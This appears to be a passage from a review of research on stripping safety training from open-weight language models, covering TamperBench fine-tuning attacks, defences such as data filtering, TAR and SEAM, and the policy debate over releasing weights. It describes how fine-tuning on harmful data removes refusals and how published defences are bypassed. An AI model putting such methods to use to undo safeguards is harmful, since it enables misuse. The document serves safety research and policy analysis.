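In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 and five models with added defences. They used nine tampering methods: six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one alters its internal activations while it runs. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

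They scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was, so an answer that complied but gave little useful detail scored low. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

A worst case picked from hundreds of attempts is a fair measure for an open-weight model, even though it will include some luck, because an attacker can also make many attempts and keep the best copy. The choice of method made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on harmful data, the method Yang and colleagues used, averaged 0.82 across the models, and the most effective method averaged 0.84.

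Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. A model that weak is of little use to an attacker, which is why Yang and colleagues had also measured ability.

*Shadow Alignment* attacked chat models, but *TamperBench* found that chat training doesn't always make a model more useful to an attacker. The chat versions of Llama 3 generally became more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers and not because they refused less. In the Qwen3 family the order was reversed. The 4-billion-parameter chat model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, and its base version averaged 0.84.

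In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 15 language models lost safety behaviour after very little training, including in categories of harm that the training had not covered.

Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. Neither result suggests that size protects a model's safety training. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and larger models may score higher partly because they write more specific and convincing answers.

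## Can weights be released safely if safety training can be removed?

Yang and colleagues thought weights could be released safely, and they ended *Shadow Alignment* by supporting open release. They defended publishing their attack by arguing that malicious people might otherwise use it in secret. To make release safer, they suggested filtering harmful text out of the training data, making safety training harder to undo, and building models that stop working when someone trains them for harm. They described each idea in about a sentence and tested none of them, but other researchers have since tested all three.

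### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker who then removes the model's refusals still can't get that information from it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on a version without text related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, and the stricter version of the filter dropped all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

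To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of these questions right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models knew much less about this subject than the unfiltered one but did about as well on unrelated tests.

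The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Yang's 100 examples came to roughly 18,000 words, but that attack only had to make a model use information it had already learned, while this one had to teach it a subject.

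O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what these models were trained on. They expect good data to be harder to get than the extra training steps. The benchmark and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

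A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could make up for some of what it never learned. Another defence, added after pretraining, made supplied passages less effective, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

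Filtering training data works better for dangerous knowledge than for behaviour such as hate speech. A particular laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily infer it. Hate speech requires no specialist facts, so a model can produce it from general language ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why two other teams had less success with filtering out toxic text. After safety training, those teams' filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

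If the hypothesis is right, filtering would hardly lower the violation rates in *Shadow Alignment*. One of the three test categories was hate speech, and another was malware, which depends largely on programming skills that developers want their models to have. Filtering is more promising against a few severe harms that depend on specialist knowledge.

Filtering the training data probably also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but a model can learn a fact from half of the documents that contain it.

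*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) later applied data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the one-billion-parameter version needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model protected by filtering alone.

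*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities.

### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse with the weights it has now. To improve tamper resistance, meaning how well safeguards survive deliberate changes to the model, a developer can include the attack in the training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack does less damage. In simplified form, the objective is:

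minimise H(A(θ)) + λU(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. H measures how harmful the attacked copy is, U measures the original model's errors on ordinary text, and λ sets how much those errors count. The weakness is that A covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate.

Tamirisa and colleagues published a well-known method of this kind, TAR, in 2024. When Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *TamperBench*, its highest harmfulness score after tampering was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. But even before tampering, the defence had cut the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to 18%. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who used TAR would give every user a much worse model and make attacks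 only slightly less effective.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three models. Under malicious tampering, four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, and attackers could still raise average harmfulness to at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

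These results are much worse than the defences' own papers suggest. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by other researchers, the best defences lasted several hundred steps. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the people who built the defence, so it needs independent testing.

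Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, against a short attack in which 2% of the examples were harmful. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR, even after tuning, kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model. Such defences might help a company whose customers slip a few harmful examples into a hosted fine-tuning service, but someone who holds the weights has no reason to use the weaker attack.

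### Models that break when someone retrains them

Licences and access agreements stop working once a model's weights are in circulation. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues therefore tried to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to start from scratch. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender, while it could still learn to classify their professions. Blocking one narrow task in a small model is far easier than blocking every kind of harmful request to a chat model.

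Yang and colleagues had something more drastic in mind, a model that harmful training would destroy. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built one with a method they call SEAM. It relies on gradients, which describe how a model's loss changes as its weights change. If g_h is the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks, a small training step of size η on harmful examples changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about:

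−η(g_h · g_b)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Learning to answer harmful questions then does not damage the model's other abilities, and may even improve them. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the product negative. Each step of the attack then increases the loss on ordinary tasks.

Wang and colleagues built this protection into Llama-2-7B using seven categories of harm, then attacked the model with examples from seven other categories. They measured harmfulness with an automatic classifier that gives scores from 0 to 100, and ability as the average score on four standard tests.

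| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Intermediate | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack ruined the protected model, as the defence was designed to ensure. The weakest attack is more worrying because it narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' standard, which requires an attack to raise harmfulness above 10 and leave ability above 30. They tested several attacks designed with the defence in mind, but left to future work those that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. They also did not test very large models.

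SDD, a related defence also from 2025, aims to make a model's answers worse during harmful fine-tuning, but independent results are poor. It was one of the four defences that barely changed harmfulness in *TamperBench*. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences of this kind leave harmful knowledge in the model.

### Should developers release the weights anyway?

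Lermen and colleagues, who had removed the refusals of the largest Llama 2 chat model, concluded that developers should limit a model's distribution if they can't limit its behaviour. They accepted that public weights help safety research, but expected the harm to outweigh the benefits as models improved.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had already identified the main problem with restricting access, which is that it works only if every developer of a similarly capable model does the same. Otherwise, an attacker can use whichever model is open. This objection is weaker when a model would be clearly more capable than every other open one. The developer's decision then does change what attackers can get, and a release cannot be undone.

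Nathan Lambert took the opposite view in Interconnects, arguing that refusals built into public weights protect a developer from liability but do little to stop misuse, so developers should release the weights anyway. Meta would still have reason to do safety training, because it needs safe models for its own products.

Holding whoever runs a modified model responsible for it works reasonably well when a company offers the model to the public, because regulators and courts can find the company. It does little about a person who runs a private copy, which is the case *Shadow Alignment* examined. Lambert was also writing in 2023, before anyone had shown that particular abilities of these models were a serious risk. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its hosted models, as a precaution, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Open-weight models tended to be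 only six to twelve months behind hosted ones.

Others consider a new open model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already get. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another one protects nobody. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after publication. But it also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added only a little. For example, if ten successive releases each made attackers a hypothetical 5% more capable, the total increase would be 63%. Developers therefore also have to assess how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

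Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argued in the Stanford policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that letting customers fine-tune hosted models undermines the debate's assumption that hosted models are safer. They had removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They advised policymakers to focus less on whether weights are public and more on how people use models and on sharing information and safeguards. They also wanted companies to warn customers that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

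The comparison holds only while the fine-tuning service is open and poorly guarded. The brief acknowledges that hosted models may become easier to protect in future, with some loss of customer privacy.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate misuse by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests. In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI called this a "key flaw" because attackers can modify the model. It cited *Shadow Alignment* and other papers as evidence that attackers can remove the model's safeguards. The paper was therefore part of the case for testing models differently, though the citation doesn't show that it was decisive.

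OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do after fine-tuning. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it did worse than o3, an OpenAI hosted model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

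OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached that level in testing. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

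This test is much better than counting refusals, but it only shows the minimum that attackers could achieve. OpenAI acknowledged that its training data was small and incomplete, and that adding back the documents it had filtered out might have made the model more dangerous. The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss. OpenAI expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods.

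### Rules and industry positions in 2026

Much of the industry opposed restrictions on open weights in 2026. In a letter of 24 July, organisations urged US policymakers to avoid premature limits, arguing that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Anthropic, which keeps its best models' weights private, also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

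Export controls are one possible restriction, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at certain points in the supply chain. Part of the reason, as Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had explained, is that controls on advanced chips can hinder someone from training a large model, but adapting a finished one takes far less hardware.

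The US government has also set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the review exempted open-weight models from US companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If so, the review leaves out the models for which checks before release matter most, because nobody can recall them afterwards.
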